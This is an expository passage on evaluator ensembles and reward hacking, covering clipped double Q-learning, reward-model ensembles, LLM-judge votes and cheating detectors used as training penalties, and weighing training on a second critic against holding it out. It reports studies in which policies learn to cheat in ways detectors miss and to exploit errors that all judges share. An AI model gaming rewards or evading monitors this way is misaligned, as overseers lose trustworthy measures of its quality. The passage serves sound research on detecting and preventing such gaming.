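Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty helps with an error that both critics make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this as follows. If every letter's true quality were higher by some amount $h$, which may differ between letters, and every critic's error were lower by the same $h$, the scores would not change, and neither would any measure of disagreement computed from them. The scores therefore can't distinguish a good letter from a bad one that all the critics overrate by the same amount. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble, which a held-out critic provides only if it doesn't share the error.

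### Clipped double Q-learning

Taking the minimum of two critics was standard in reinforcement learning before anyone tried it on language models. Ordinary double Q-learning picks an action using one set of value estimates and evaluates it using the other. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found that this did not fully prevent overestimation when one network, the actor, learns to choose actions that another network, the critic, values highly. The two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent.

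Their remedy, **clipped double Q-learning**, trains both critics towards the lower of their two estimates:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is the action that the actor would take in the next state. The second critic can lower the target but never raise it. Suppose the actor was trained on $Q_1$, which gives that action a value of 10. If $Q_2$ gives it 7, the target uses 7, since the actor is probably exploiting an error in $Q_1$. If $Q_2$ gives it 12, the target uses 10, as it would with one critic.

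Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates tends to make the values too low, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider far preferable to making them too high. The actor keeps choosing actions that its critic overestimates, so those errors spread to the estimates for earlier states, whereas it avoids actions that the critic underestimates, so those errors mostly don't spread. Taking the minimum also favours states whose values the critics can estimate precisely, because the noisier the two estimates are, the further the lower one falls below the true value on average.

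The underestimation is still a drawback. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later variant that uses a weighted combination of the minimum and the average. The original version remains in use, and the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it.

Fujimoto and colleagues could train on both critics and still check the critics' accuracy, because they worked with simulated robots. They ran the policy for 1,000 episodes and compared the critics' estimates with the rewards the policy earned. Developers of a writing assistant can't do this, because they have no simulator that returns the true quality of a letter.

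### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' synthetic design with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five proxies on these labels, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat a single proxy. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Only the mean showed a Goodhart turn, which occurred with noisy labels, as the dilution argument would suggest.

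Under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, training on the minimum score or the variance-penalised score reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final quality. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality considerably. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance of the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score.

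These results are good evidence that an ensemble like this helps against errors that come from the random seed, which are the errors it can average out. Like Gao and colleagues' results, they can't be used to find the gold model's mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead, and were less optimistic. They used a larger reward model, which took no part in the selection, to measure how often best-of-n summaries beat the untuned policy's. With the largest reward models used for selection, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for the average of five models with the same base, and 90% for the average of five with different bases. The choice of objective mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives.

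In their reinforcement-learning runs, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the objective was still improving. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles whose members had different bases. Training on those ensembles still produced the lists and copied passages described earlier, because every member rewarded them. The researchers would have had only the ensemble's rising score if they had not also used two evaluators outside the objective, the larger reward model and PaLM 2.

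Five reward models also take more compute to run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single network three scoring layers and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to save compute, such as averaging the weights of several models into one, or training small sets of extra weights on a shared base. The shared base reduces the compute these methods need, but it is also a known source of shared errors.

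### Averages and votes of language-model judges

By 2025 the minimum and the variance penalty were established baselines for newer methods, as in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). More recent work has tested whether the same idea protects a policy trained on language-model judges, with mostly discouraging results.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the answers. Four models, one of them the policy itself, judged each solution, and the reward was the average logarithm of the probability they gave to "Yes". A single low score reduces this reward more than it would reduce a plain average. If three judges give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 0.29. The reward curve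 was smoother than with one judge. Accuracy against the answer key, which was not part of the reward, improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

A vote among judges can also pass a doubt they share on to the model being trained. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. To teach the models caution, they made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the answers the models gave before this training. At that setting, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire.

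A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers in the training set that named the capital of a former state. On questions outside the training set, the tuned models then refused to name 85% to 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before tuning. Single judges at the same strictness had caused losses of 53% to 98%, so the vote gave no clear protection. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate looked normal. An outside answer key would have revealed the loss only to someone who broke the results down by type of question.

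*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a small gain from averaging. Five reward models were used to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean of their scores picked a correct solution for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13, and the best single reward model for 9. None of the alternatives differed significantly from the mean. On average across the reward models, using five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. The reduction in inflation was much clearer. The solutions came from a very weak model that solved 3% of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

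### Detectors as penalties or filters

A second critic can also detect only cheating. Developers can use such a detector during training as a **penalty**, subtracting points from flagged outputs, or for **screening**, dropping flagged outputs so that the policy learns nothing from them. In both cases the detector shapes the policy and is no longer held out.

*Steering RL Training* tested detectors for both penalties and screening on a small model that could earn a programming reward without solving the problem. With a perfect detector, both methods prevented nearly all the cheating, and the model also learned to program well. With imperfect detectors, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening but harmed the model's programming more. A **probe**, which reads the model's internal activations, worked better as a detector than a language-model judge. The study confirmed these results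 with each problem's full set of tests, which the model could not alter. It ran each setting only three times, and the outcomes varied a good deal.

Later work with the same model and a similar task was less encouraging. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each setting ten times. With simple penalties, most runs ended in cheating whether the detector was a probe or a judge, because the policies learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. The probe had done better in the earlier study, perhaps because it had learned from examples of the same kind of cheating and training was half as long.

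A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes matched or outperformed real ones that were at least as accurate, because a policy can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern. Stronger judges held up better than weaker ones. Wong and colleagues used a more careful design, including easier problems and more sensitive detectors, to reduce cheating to its pre-training level in some settings, but no method eliminated cheating without some loss of performance.

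Some of the runs were also checked with three judges that had played no part in training. These judges became less accurate too, losing roughly three quarters as much accuracy as the judge in the objective. A held-out judge would have detected some of the cheating that the training judge missed, but underestimated the amount. Again, the reliable check was a set of correct tests.

### Deciding where the second critic belongs

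Training on both critics makes sense when a held-out check could not change a decision. In the normal model, more selection never lowers quality, so the developers would send the same letter even if they knew its score was inflated. Holding B out would lower quality by 0.27 (1.77 against 2.05) and give them information they couldn't use. The case for training on both is also strong when the developers have another way to measure quality, such as a simulator, an answer key or a person who will read every letter anyway. It also applies when tuning is light, because quality is then unlikely to have passed its peak.

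Supporters of holding B out can reply that developers seldom know whether their critic's errors are so harmless. In the example where detail $x$ gives a letter a quality of $x-x^2/8$, critic A's score is $x$. Suppose B happens to measure quality exactly. Tuning on the mean of the two scores leads to $x=8$, where quality is back to zero. If the developers tune on A alone and stop when B's score starts to fall, they stop at $x=4$, where quality peaks at 2.

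Tuning on the minimum of the two critics' scores also ends at $x=4$, without anyone having to monitor a score curve, and this is the best argument for a cautious objective. But the minimum here is B's score, so the policy is now optimising against B and will find whatever mistakes B makes. The developers can no longer use B to detect those mistakes. A held-out critic would also let them reject a bad run outright.

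Whether to train on both critics depends on how bad an unnoticed loss of quality would be. Doing so has little downside for a team that drafts routine letters and reads them before sending. But if a team tunes a model for thousands of steps and releases the result to people who can't judge it, a hidden decline could do more harm than the extra quality would do good.

If the critics are reward models that would otherwise share their training data, holding one out may reduce the attainable gain less than expected. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, this gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for $M$ comparisons, so setting aside half of 100,000 comparisons to train a second critic would lower it by only about 3%. The loss is larger when few of the comparisons are relevant to each prompt. Splitting the data also would not stop both critics from learning the labellers' mistakes.

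#### Three critics

With a third critic, C, developers can train on the other two and use C as a check. If all the errors are independent, this gives an expected quality of 2.05, only 0.12 less than training on all three. C's score for the winner also averages 2.05, while the score being optimised averages 3.07, so developers can see the full inflation.

C is a weaker check if the critics' errors are correlated, and training on the average of the other two weakens it further. Averaging cancels errors peculiar to each training critic, so C may share a larger proportion of the error that remains. If every pair of critics has an error correlation of 0.5, C's score is inflated by two thirds as much as the average, compared with half as much as a single critic's score when training uses only that critic.

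Developers also have to choose which critic to keep back, and the most different one is the most useful in either role. Suppose that A and B have an error correlation of 0.5 and that C's errors are independent of both:

| Train on | Check with | Quality | Score in the objective | Score from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 1.90 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| A and C | B | 2.05 | 3.07 | 2.56 |

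Training on C adds 0.15 of quality, but B then overstates the result by about 0.5. If C is a group of experts, training on C may be impractical, since they have time to read a few hundred finished letters but not to score the many thousands that training would need.
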